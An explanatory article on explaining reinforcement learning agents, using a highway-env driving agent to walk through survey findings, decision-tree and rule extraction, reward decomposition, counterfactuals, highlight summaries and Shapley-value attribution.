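# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: measuring how each feature of the environment affects their decisions

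## What a reinforcement learning agent is and what can be explained about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Over very many repetitions, training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists Go, StarCraft II, car racing and drone racing among the contests in which such agents have beaten human champions.

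Modern agents usually store what they have learned in a neural network, as a large set of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from reading the weights which parts of the environment led to a particular action, so researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for other ways to find out. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. Explanations matter in automated driving, for example, where a passenger, an engineer and a crash investigator may all need to know why a car braked. A good explanation should help people trust the car where it is reliable and distrust it where it is not.

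### One car on a highway

The driving agent in the open-source simulator highway-env is simple enough to describe completely. Under the default settings in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, it drives one car among 50 others on a four-lane road for 40 seconds, and each second it chooses whether to speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on.

The agent observes a small table. According to Farama Foundation's *Observations*, each row describes one car and each column gives one property: whether the car is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in those two directions. The first row gives the speed and lane of the agent's own car. The other rows give positions and speeds relative to that car, so a row might describe a car 8 metres ahead, 4 metres to the side and 1.5 metres per second slower. The table has five rows and five columns by default, so the observation consists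 of 25 numbers, each of which is a feature.

Each feature in this table belongs to a row, not to a particular car. Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the output of a simple neural network depends on the order of the rows, so the network treats a familiar scene as new if two cars swap rows. An explanation that "the speed in row three" caused a lane change therefore also has to identify which car was in that row at the time.

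The reward rises with speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and a collision costs 1. The Farama Foundation's code adds up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. What training maximises is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the decision at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a crash with a reward of −1 counts as −1 if it directly follows the present decision, as −0.66 if it is delayed by four decisions, and as −0.12 if it is delayed by twenty.

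The discount factor can change how a car drives. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to race in a realistic console game. They used discount factors of about 0.98 at ten decisions a second, which leaves a reward ten seconds away with roughly 13 percent of its weight. Braking reduces progress now and increases it later, so discounting weakens the incentive to brake, and the team added a penalty for touching the walls. Without the penalty, the car did not brake at all and ground along the walls through sharp curves. When the penalty had a fixed size, the agent either ignored it or braked to a standstill, depending on that size. The agent learned to race well only when the penalty grew with the square of the car's speed. Part of the reason a car does not brake can therefore lie in the reward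 and the discount factor, neither of which appears in this agent's observation.

The policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. Two further quantities measure how good a situation is for an agent that follows a given policy. The value of a state s is the return the agent can expect from there, and the value of an action a in that state is the return it can expect if it takes a first and then goes back to its policy:

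v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that passes two junctions on the way to its destination. Each turn gives a reward of −1, arriving adds 10, and rewards are not discounted. The car needs two turns from the first junction, so the value of that state is 10 − 2 = 8. It needs only one from the second, so the value there is 9. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the drive, so the value of that action is −1, compared with 9 for the correct turn.

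Many agents learn by estimating these action values. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent takes an action, collects a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, and the algorithm then corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the new one based on the last step, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Li and colleagues observe that most driving research uses this "model-free" approach, in which the agent learns directly from experience, because accurate models of how traffic will respond are hard to obtain. This makes the agent harder to explain, since it contains no explicit forecast of the traffic that an engineer could inspect.

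### Features and characteristics

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent observes the complete state of the world, which no car on a real road does. Li and colleagues describe the usual extension, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation containing only part of the state.

An environment characteristic is any property of the world the agent acts in, whether or not the agent observes it, while a feature is one item of the observation. In highway-env, traffic density is a characteristic but not a feature. The experimenter sets it before the run, and no column of the observation table records it, although it affects the gaps between cars. The distance to the car ahead is a feature because it has its own column.

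A characteristic that the agent never observes can still shape its policy, as road grip does for the Gran Turismo agent. This agent receives its speed and acceleration, its angle to the track, distances to the track edges, the curvature of the road ahead, its last steering command and a signal for wall contact, but no measure of grip. When Fuchs and colleagues lowered the grip without retraining, the agent corrected its line in most places but took the three sharpest curves too aggressively and hit the outer edge. When they raised the grip, it overestimated the outward force in two curves and brushed the inner edge. Both errors are consistent with the agent driving for the grip it had trained on, which is how Fuchs and colleagues explain the low-grip case. A method that only scores the agent's inputs could not have identified grip as the cause, because grip is not an input.

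Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found the same thing when training driving agents. Their first agents took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator didn't limit grip. Later training added a grip limit that varied from car to car and was hidden from the agents. It also added two hidden multipliers, between 0.9 and 1.1, that made each car respond slightly more or less strongly to steering and acceleration. The multipliers give firmer evidence than the grip limit, because policies trained without them steered too much or too little in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, and made no meaningful progress there. The observation was the same with or without the multipliers, and only the training environment differed.

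Much of the technical literature calls such a hidden characteristic a "context". In *Observations Meet Actions* (2025), the context is chosen at random at the start of each run, and the agent has to infer it from the effects of its actions. According to *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), trained policies tend to overfit to the context they were trained in. The racing agent in the sharp curves seems to be an example.

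An agent's training experience and what it observes can differ independently, and a good experiment varies them separately. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, trained some steering-and-throttle policies on dry asphalt only and others on a surface that switched at random between asphalt and ice. They also built "oracle" versions that receive the true surface as an extra input. Comparing a policy trained only on asphalt with one trained on both surfaces shows the effect of experiencing ice, while comparing the latter with its oracle version shows the effect of observing the surface directly.

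*SceneFactory* (2026) compares two policies in a way that cannot make this separation. One trained with a wet surface in a tenth of its simulated worlds and received four numbers describing the surface. The other trained only on dry asphalt, so its four numbers never changed. In one test condition, the performance of both policies collapsed almost identically, and the paper concludes that physics mattered more than policy there. The policy trained partly on wet surfaces seemed to brake more gently on slippery roads, but it was no more successful on short routes. Poor grip can evidently ruin a car's return even when the policy makes hardly any difference.

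### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation for a reinforcement learning agent. Explaining behaviour means saying why the agent took a particular action, explaining an outcome means saying why it earned a particular return, and explaining a prediction means saying why someone, or some part of the agent, expected a particular return.

Their two junctions show that a feature can explain an agent's behaviour without explaining the outcome. Each junction has a sign with an arrow and a distance. Suppose the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. At the first junction, the arrow points right and the car turns right, so the arrow explains the behaviour. It doesn't explain the outcome, because the left-hand route is equally long and the return would have been 8 either way. At the second junction, the arrow explains both. A car that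 could not read it would have to guess between an action with a return of 9 and one with a return of −1, which gives 4 on average, so the arrow adds 5 to the expected return.

The distance on the sign doesn't affect what this car does or the return it gets, so it doesn't explain the car's driving. It does explain an observer's prediction of the return. An observer who reads "10 miles" can predict a return of 8, and one who reads "2 miles" can predict 9, while one who doesn't know the distance can only predict the average of 8.5.

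Beechey and colleagues give a starker example from noughts and crosses, in which an agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block. Those two marks receive the highest scores in the explanation of the outcome, because an agent that overlooked them would lose. But every square scores zero in the explanation of the prediction, because the expected result is a draw from any position, so no square helps to predict it.

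The distinction matters for driving because many driving agents contain a predictor. In actor-critic training, which Li and colleagues call widely adopted for vehicle control, one network, the actor, chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates the return. An engineer who explains the critic's output learns which features lower the estimated return. This is useful for building a warning light, but those features may have little to do with why the car braked. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work on scoring features often left unclear which of the three it was explaining, and that none of it explained outcomes.

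### Kinds of explanation and kinds of evidence

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one choice, such as the lane change in the twelfth second. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance how it uses the gap to the car ahead. Averaging many local explanations gives a global one, but this can hide features that matter only in rare situations. On a mostly empty road, the gap to the car ahead might have an average score near zero and still determine every emergency stop.

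Explanations also differ in origin. Saulières calls an explanation intrinsic when the policy is interpretable by design, as a short list of rules or a small decision tree is, and post-hoc when it is produced after training, without changing the policy. An intrinsic explanation is the policy itself, so only a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the policy. The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation is how well it matches what the policy computes or depends on.

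Attribution, one of four kinds of evidence common in this literature, gives each feature a score for its contribution to an action, a return or a prediction. The score is often a Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be revealed.

Masking hides a feature from a trained policy, typically by overwriting it with a placeholder, and measures what changes. Choosing the placeholder requires care. In highway-env, a relative position of zero puts the other car exactly where the agent's car is, while a whole row of zeros means there is no car.

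An intervention changes one characteristic of the environment, such as grip or traffic density, and holds the rest fixed. Because it acts on the environment rather than on the agent's input, it can change characteristics that the agent does not observe.

In retraining ablation, researchers train a new agent without the feature and compare its return with the original agent's. This tests whether the task requires the feature, since the new agent can learn to use a proxy, another feature that carries much of the same information.

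### Why sequences of decisions are harder to explain

Many of these tools come from work on classifiers, such as programs that label photographs, where each answer is right or wrong on its own and has no influence on the next photograph. An agent's action affects the situations it faces next, and the action can't be judged right or wrong on its own.

An agent's actions often bring rewards only later. Fuchs and colleagues wanted their agent to drive the fastest lap, but a lap time arrives once per lap and is hard to trace back to single actions, so they rewarded progress along the track instead. The benefit of an action can still be delayed, as when their agent starts to slow down about 100 metres before a hairpin. Slowing down there just loses progress at first, so an explanation based only on the next reward would make the braking look like a mistake.

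An agent's actions also change what it observes later. Suppose an experimenter hides the gap to the car ahead for one second and the agent fails to brake. A second later the gap is smaller, the agent has fewer sensible options, and it may be in a situation it rarely met in training. By the end of the run, the loss in return combines the effect of the missing measurement with the effect of everything that followed. Small disturbances can grow this way. When Fuchs and colleagues delayed their agent's reactions by 20 milliseconds, it lapped almost as fast as before, but at 100 milliseconds it braked too late for the sharpest curve, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds.

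When Beechey and colleagues explain an agent's outcomes, they assume that it lacks the feature only in the state under study and has full information everywhere else. This measures how much knowing the feature in that state contributes to the outcome, but not how much worse a driver would do without it for the whole trip.

Memory makes an agent's actions even harder to explain. One of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained carries information from one step to the next, so its action can depend on something that is no longer in the observation. The other network acts only on the current observation, so a list of current features can cover everything its action depends on.

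Having an agent repeat the same drive with one thing changed is impractical and dangerous on a public road, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists ten small driving tasks in highway-env, including merging, parking and crossing an intersection. The Atari games, written for a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, give the agent screen images and reward it with points. nuPlan builds its scenes from human driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and can run them in closed loop, so that the agent's actions determine what it observes next.

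## Literature surveys: the methods used to explain policies

Scoring features is one way to explain a reinforcement learning agent. For example, some researchers instead copy the policy into a decision tree, and others pick out short clips of the agent's most important moments. Several surveys collect and sort this work. The most recent, by Saulières, appeared in October 2026 and covers papers up to 2024.

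### What researchers have worked on

Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, added papers cited by the works those surveys covered, and searched Google Scholar with keywords such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent". A paper from that search qualified if it proposed or used a method for explaining an agent, regardless of how many citations it had. The survey sorts the papers by what they explain and how. It counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and 13 that explain a sequence of actions, such as those taken during one drive.

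These figures add up to 279, but Saulières counts only 238 papers directly within the field. Eighteen works appear in more than one category of the survey's tables, two of them three times, which adds 20 duplicate entries. Several of these works use SHAP, whose scores can explain one action or, collected over many situations, a whole policy. About 30 other entries come from neighbouring research that aimed for better performance, and Saulières includes them because their policies or models happen to be readable. Together, the two groups slightly exceed the difference of 41, and Saulières doesn't reconcile the totals, so they are approximate.

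Half of the policy-level works aim for a policy that people can read. In 54 of them, researchers train a readable policy from the start, such as a set of rules or an equation. In the other 34, they train a readable copy of an opaque policy.

At the action level, 54 works score features. Of these, 32 use saliency maps and 15 use SHAP or LIME, which can score the inputs of any model. (The survey's list has 16, though, with 13 under SHAP and 3 under LIME.) Saliency maps need an image to mark, and most of the experiments with them used Atari games. The highway-env agent observes numbers rather than images, so much of this work doesn't apply to it directly.

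Sequences have received the least attention, although a crash investigator would usually want to explain a sequence. Saulières suggests that researchers have followed work on classifiers, where it makes sense to explain either one decision or the whole model. The number of works on sequences also depends on how the survey defines its categories. Another 13 works show people selected sequences of an agent's behaviour, but Saulières counts them at the policy level because the clips are meant to summarise the policy.

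A survey like this shows where researchers have put their effort, but not which methods work, because a method can become popular just by being easy to borrow from image classification. Only 55 of the 238 works tested their explanations in a user study. Saulières also counts 55 that compared their explanations with those of another method for explaining reinforcement learning. Most of the methods in the survey therefore lack direct evidence that they help anyone or improve on the alternatives.

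### Four ways of sorting the methods

*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) used stricter criteria. It included only peer-reviewed studies in English whose main aim was explanation, and it left out work on several agents learning together. Bekkemoen found 136 studies by searching five databases and 53 more by following citations to and from those, for a total of 189. Most date from 2017 to mid-2022. Because the two surveys apply different rules, the difference between 189 and 238 is weak evidence of how fast the field has grown.

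Bekkemoen's survey distinguishes agents that people can understand directly, agents with built-in explanations, and explanations added after training. It links these groups to questions that users ask, such as "why did the agent do _?" and "how can I get the agent to do _?" An engineer who already has such a question will probably find a usable method fastest by starting from these links. The appendix lists each study's test environment, whether it included a user study, and whether its code is public.

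A 2022 survey by Milani and colleagues covers 49 studies. According to Bekkemoen's summary, it sorts them by which part of reinforcement learning supplies the explanation: the agent's current observation, its training experience and environment, or its long-term behaviour. The scheme suits an engineer who suspects that the cause of an agent's behaviour lies outside its observation, as with the Gran Turismo agent's missing wall penalty.

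Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explanations based on features, states, training data and the model itself. The training data category, which has no counterpart among Saulières's three levels, covers methods that estimate how much each training example shaped the policy. These could reveal, for instance, that a car brakes hard because of a handful of simulated crashes. The scheme also clarifies how to test an explanation. Researchers remove the features, states or training examples it marks as critical and check whether performance drops, then remove the others instead and check that performance hardly changes.

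| Survey | Main categories | What is easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| Saulières | Policy, sequence, action | Methods for a whole policy, one drive or one decision |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance, learning process and environment, long-term behaviour | The part of reinforcement learning that supplies the explanation |
| Bekkemoen | Readable agents, built-in explanations, explanations added after training | A method that answers a given user's question |
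| Cheng and colleagues | Features, states, training data, model | What to remove in order to test the explanation |

Surveys can place the same method under quite different headings. EDGE (2021) learns to predict the final reward of a recorded run and marks the time steps that matter most to the prediction. Saulières lists it among explanations of sequences, while Cheng and colleagues list it among explanations based on states and describe it as a global explanation of the policy. A reader who checks only one heading in one survey can therefore miss relevant work.

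### Copying a policy into a decision tree

An engineer who wants to know how a car drives in general can use a decision tree, a flowchart of questions in which every path ends in an action. For the highway agent, the first question might be whether the gap ahead is shorter than 15 metres. If it is, the next might be whether the lane to the left is free. Trees are the most common form for readable copies of a policy, used in 17 of the 34 works that Saulières counts.

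The simplest way to copy the agent is to run it, record each observation with the action the agent took, and train a decision tree to predict the action. When the tree drives the car, a small error takes the car into a situation the original agent never encountered. The recordings contain no example of what to do there, so further errors follow.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree choose the actions during training. For each observation the tree encounters, the algorithm records the action the original policy would have taken. It adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. After repeating this process, it keeps the tree that performs best.

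VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state s is the difference between its value and the value of the worst action available there:

weight(s) = v(s) − min q(s, a)

For the car with two junctions on its route, both turns at the first junction lead to a return of 8, so the weight is 8 − 8 = 0 and the tree may output either turn. At the second, the correct turn leads to a return of 9 and the wrong one to −1, so the weight is 9 − (−1) = 10. The tree therefore uses its limited number of questions on the second junction, where the choice affects the return.

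Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that VIPER's trees make formal verification easier. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a policy has some property, such as never accelerating when the gap is below a certain length. If the tree drives the car, the proof applies to the car. If the neural network drives and the tree only explains its decisions, the proof covers only the tree, and the engineer still has to find out how closely the tree matches the network.

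It is difficult to measure well how faithfully a decision tree reproduces a network's policy. Bekkemoen describes a common test, which is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network agree. Saulières lists the difference in performance between the two among proposed metrics. Neither measure rules out a serious mismatch. In a highway run of 40 decisions, a tree that agrees with the network on 39 scores 97.5 percent, even if the one it gets wrong is the emergency stop. A tree can also earn the same return as the network while using different features, for example by reacting to a proxy for the feature the network uses.

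A more faithful tree usually needs more questions, which makes it harder to read. Some researchers keep trees small by asking about weighted sums of features. Dai and colleagues, in a 2022 study that Saulières describes, built such a tree with 1.1 percent as many parameters as the network it copied. But few passengers would find it helpful to read questions like "is 0.4 times the gap minus 1.2 times the closing speed above zero?"

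### Learning rules from the agent's behaviour

Researchers can also answer this question with rules instead of a tree. Veronese and colleagues extract rules with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. Their driving agent crosses an intersection in highway-env. It observes the positions, speeds and headings of up to 15 vehicles and can slow down, hold its speed or speed up. It receives a reward of −5 for a collision and 1 for arriving, plus a reward for driving fast.

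The method starts with a vocabulary of statements chosen by hand. For the intersection, there are six kinds of statement, which cover whether another vehicle is nearer or farther than some distance, whether it is crossing the intersection, whether it is in the same lane or directly in front, and whether the agent's own car is crossing. The method then runs the trained agent and translates each observation into the statements that are true at that moment. Each moment becomes an example in which the agent's action counts as correct and the other two actions count as wrong. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

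A rule in this vocabulary could read "slow down if a vehicle is crossing and is closer than 20 metres". In Veronese and colleagues' summary of the rules they obtained at the end of training, the car sets its speed mainly by its distance from vehicles crossing the intersection and speeds up only when none is in the way.

To check the rules, they calculate an activation rate for each action:

activation rate of a = (times the agent took a and the rules also gave a) / (times the agent took a)

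At the intersection, the rate was high for slowing down and speeding up and lower for holding speed. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the car holding its speed in many different situations, which a few rules can't describe. It is unclear which agent these rates belong to. The main text describes a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, but the results captions refer to a simple tabular agent, which stores its values in a table.

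Another limitation of the activation rate is that it is measured only over the moments when the agent took the action in question, so a rule that gave "slow down" at every moment would score 100 percent for slowing down. ILASP's search works against such rules because it treats the other actions as wrong, but the rate alone would not reveal them.

The vocabulary is a bigger limitation. The agent observes speeds and headings, but all six kinds of statement depend only on positions. If the car brakes because another vehicle is approaching fast, the rules can only express this in terms of distance. Veronese and colleagues also measure the share of rule conditions that mention each kind of statement. Distance and crossing appear most often, while "same lane" and "directly in front" hardly appear. These shares show which statements the rules need to imitate the car, but the network may still use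 the lane, with distance substituting for it in the rules.

The method did less well on a harder task, in which two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. The activation rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8 percent early in training to just under 30 percent, so most of what the robots did still fell outside the rules. The rules for picking up and putting down a shelf were the most reliable, and they stayed fairly reliable in larger warehouses.

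In the warehouse experiment, the researchers also compared rules from different stages of training and found that the agents' behaviour kept changing after the return had levelled off. Two versions of a car's software could likewise earn the same return but drive differently, and an engineer who looked only at the return would not notice.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

The action-level works that don't score features mostly explain an action by its expected consequences. Reward decomposition does this by splitting the reward into parts with names that people understand. It answers the question of what the agent gains and gives up by choosing one action over another. In highway-env, the reward already has three parts, for speed, collisions and keeping to the right:

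R = R_speed + R_collision + R_right

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the value of an action splits in the same way, provided that every part is calculated for the same policy:

q(s, a) = q_speed(s, a) + q_collision(s, a) + q_right(s, a)

In practice, researchers train the agent to estimate each part separately and add the estimates together to choose an action. Suppose the highway agent comes up behind a slow car and estimates the following values:

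| | Speed | Collisions | Keeping right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Slow down | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Difference | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The agent moves left because the gain in speed, 1.0, outweighs a slightly higher risk of collision and the loss from leaving the right-hand lane, which total 0.5. Such a list gets long when there are many parts, so the minimal sufficient explanation gives only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, here speed alone. Saulières describes a study by Stefik and colleagues that used this idea for drones delivering parcels, where the parts were different kinds of risk.

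This method works well for finding faults in a reward. For example, separate estimates for progress and wall contact would have shown Fuchs and colleagues the balance between the two at each curve when they were choosing a wall penalty for their racing agent.

This kind of explanation only covers goals, though. It can show that the car braked because of the risk of a collision, but not which of the surrounding cars posed the risk. An engineer who wants to know that still needs a method that scores features. Such goal-level explanations also usually require a specially trained agent, and their numbers are the agent's own estimates. If the agent badly underestimates the danger of an icy road, the number for collisions will be wrong.

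### Counterfactual states and sequences

A counterfactual state helps explain an agent's decision by showing what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise. For a state s in which the agent chose action a, the method looks for a similar state s′ in which it would have chosen another action, a′. With the highway agent, a program can change one number in the table at a time and run the policy on each result. If the car brakes with a gap of 8 metres and holds its speed with a gap of 14, a passenger learns that 6 more metres would have been enough for the car not to brake.

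Images need more complex methods, because changing single pixels rarely produces a meaningful scene. Saulières found five works on counterfactual states, three of which use generative adversarial networks, where one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In the version by Olson and colleagues (2021), an encoder compresses the game screen and discards information about the choice of action. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from this compressed version and the probabilities of the agent's actions. Given different probabilities, the generator produces a similar screen that should correspond to a different action.

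The resulting states may be impossible. In an example from Ms Pac-Man, the agent moved right, and the method of Olson and colleagues produced a screen in which it would supposedly have moved left, but Ms Pac-Man was missing from that screen. A later method by Huber and colleagues placed her on the left of the maze, which at least makes sense in the game. A table of cars can also describe an impossible state, for instance if moving the car ahead to 14 metres puts it on top of another car.

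Even among possible states, there are usually several answers. The car might also have kept going if the one ahead had been going 2 metres per second faster. Whether this is a smaller change than 6 extra metres depends on how the researcher weighs metres against metres per second, and a different weighting would give the passenger a different explanation.

Counterfactual sequences show how events might have unfolded if the agent had acted differently. A crash investigator could use them to ask whether a car would have avoided a crash by braking a second earlier. In a method by van der Waa and colleagues, described by Saulières, the user proposes an alternative action, and the program adjusts the agent's action values so that the agent follows the proposal for a while. The program then simulates both courses of action, using the most probable outcome at every step, and lists the differences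 in actions, situations and results. Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) combine this approach with a reward split into separate kinds, so that the comparison shows how much each kind contributed to each course.

Other methods search for the alternative automatically. Tsirtsis and colleagues look for a sequence that ends better than the real one and differs from it in at most k actions. With k = 1, the result would be the one decision an investigator should examine first. The search is efficient when the number of possible states is limited, but intractable in general when states are continuous, like positions and speeds on a road. Tsirtsis and Rodriguez later proposed a search method for that case.

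All of these methods depend on a model of what would have happened next. For a driving agent, this includes how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked earlier, which is hard to model. Using only the most probable outcome adds further distortion, because crashes tend to follow from improbable ones. The problem is much smaller in a simulator, where researchers can restart the run from the same moment and simulate what happens next.

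### Summaries made of important moments

Someone deciding whether to rely on a car may not care about any particular decision and may simply want to see how it drives when something is at stake. A hundred runs of the highway agent take more than an hour to watch, and little happens in most of that time. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects the clips worth watching. It calculates the importance of each state from the agent's action values:

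importance(s) = max q(s, a) − min q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action it values most, this importance is the same quantity that VIPER uses as a weight. The first junction has an importance of 0 and the second has an importance of 10. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the most important states and adds the moments before and after each one, so the viewer can follow what happened. The most important states may be nearly identical scenes, such as ten emergency stops behind a lorry, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, selects more varied clips.

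These clips show what the agent did, but the viewer has to work out why. Bekkemoen notes that summaries can't answer a specific "why" question, whereas a readable copy of the policy can. The clips are also deliberately unrepresentative, so a viewer who sees only the ten tensest moments of an hour has little basis for judging how often such moments occur.

HIGHLIGHTS can also miss dangers that the agent fails to recognise. If a car's observation contains no measure of grip, the car calculates the same action values for a curve on ice as for the same curve on dry asphalt. The icy curve therefore ranks no higher, and the summary may well leave it out even though the car is about to slide off the road there.

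StateMask, a 2023 method that Cheng and colleagues describe, instead measures importance by the effect on the actual return. It trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at as many moments as possible without changing the final reward much. The critical moments are those when it has to keep the agent's own action. On the icy curve, a random action could send the car off the road whether or not the agent had foreseen the danger, so this method has a better chance of detecting it. However, the method requires another round of training, in a simulator that includes ice.

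## Theory: what it means for a feature to influence a decision

HIGHLIGHTS and StateMask pick out the moments that matter in a drive. Determining which features mattered at such a moment requires a definition of a feature's contribution, because features often work in combination. Suppose a car brakes only if the gap ahead is short and the car in front is slower. Hiding either feature stops the braking, so a test that hides one feature at a time gives each full credit. If either feature were enough on its own, hiding one would change nothing, and the same test would give neither any credit.

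In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among its participants. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek applied his solution to reinforcement learning agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended the work in 2025. In their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), the features are the players in a game. The payoff is the quantity being explained, which can be the probability of an action, the return or a prediction of the return.

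### Shapley values and their axioms

A game consists of a set F of n players and a function v that gives the payoff v(C) for every group C of players. If the players are features and the payoff is an action probability, v(C) is the probability that the agent takes the action when it knows only the features in C. A player's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when that player joins the group, taken over all possible orders in which the players can join one at a time.

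Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the second party to join a coalition gives it a majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible joining orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as the others.

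In symbols, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group C that does not include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in C join before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
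| Efficiency | The scores add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none | φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(F) − v(∅) |
| Linearity | In a weighted sum of two games, a feature's score is the same weighted sum of its two scores | φᵢ(αu + βv) = αφᵢ(u) + βφᵢ(v) |
| Symmetry | Two features that always add the same amount get the same score | φᵢ = φⱼ if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C ∪ {j}) for every C without i and j |
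| Nullity | A feature that never adds anything gets zero | φᵢ = 0 if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C) for every C without i |

Beechey and colleagues remark that nullity follows from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but this seems to be a mistake. Dividing the payoff equally among all features satisfies those three properties, yet it gives a share to a feature that never changes the payoff.

### Two agents that take the same turns

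On the route with two junctions, the first sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. Beechey and colleagues consider two agents that might be driving it. Agent A follows the arrow and picks a turn at random if it can't see the arrow. Agent B can tell which way to go from either the arrow or the distance, so it picks at random only if it sees neither. Their probabilities of turning right at the first junction are:

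| | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two features can join in only two orders, so each score is the average of two changes. For Agent A:

φ(direction) = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ(distance) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

In each line, the first bracket is the change when the feature joins first and the second is the change when it joins after the other feature. For Agent B:

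φ(direction) = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

φ(distance) = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, which is how much the probability of turning right increases when the agent sees the whole sign instead of nothing. The scores for turning left have the same sizes but opposite signs.

The two agents take exactly the same turns when they can see the whole sign. Their scores differ only because of what they would do if part of it were hidden. The descriptions of these agents specify that behaviour, but a neural network usually has no such specification, because it needs a number for every input and has no output for "distance unknown". Calculating its Shapley values therefore requires a rule for filling in the last three columns of the table, and the scores depend on that rule.

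### What it means for a feature to be unknown

Beechey and colleagues consider two rules for hiding features in SVERL. Both leave the trained policy unchanged and average its outputs over possible values of the hidden features. They object to training a new agent without the feature because that agent solves a different problem and might not resemble the old one. A fixed placeholder could also replace the feature, but a network trained without the placeholder has not learned to treat it as missing information.

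Conditional removal averages over the states that are consistent with what the agent still knows:

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Here S is a state drawn at random from those the agent visits under its own policy, and the condition keeps only states where the known features have their current values s_C. Beechey and colleagues prefer this rule. They prove that it gives the policy whose action probabilities have the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's, among all policies that use only the known features.

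The car on the two-junction route sees only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", equally often. Given only the distance, 10 miles, the only consistent state is the first junction, where the car turns right. Conditional removal therefore fills in the table with Agent B's numbers, and direction and distance get 0.25 each. Distance gets half the credit even if the car's program is the single rule "follow the arrow" and never reads the distance, because the distance is correlated with the arrow.

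Marginal removal ignores that correlation. It keeps the known features and draws the hidden ones from everything the agent encounters, whether or not they fit:

v(C) = E[ π(s_C, S_rest, a) ]

For the arrow-following program, this rule gives direction 0.5 and distance 0, the same numbers as for Agent A. A feature that the policy never uses always scores zero under this rule, and Beechey and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 that recommend the rule for that reason. But the calculation depends on what the car would do at signs reading "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles", neither of which exists on the route.

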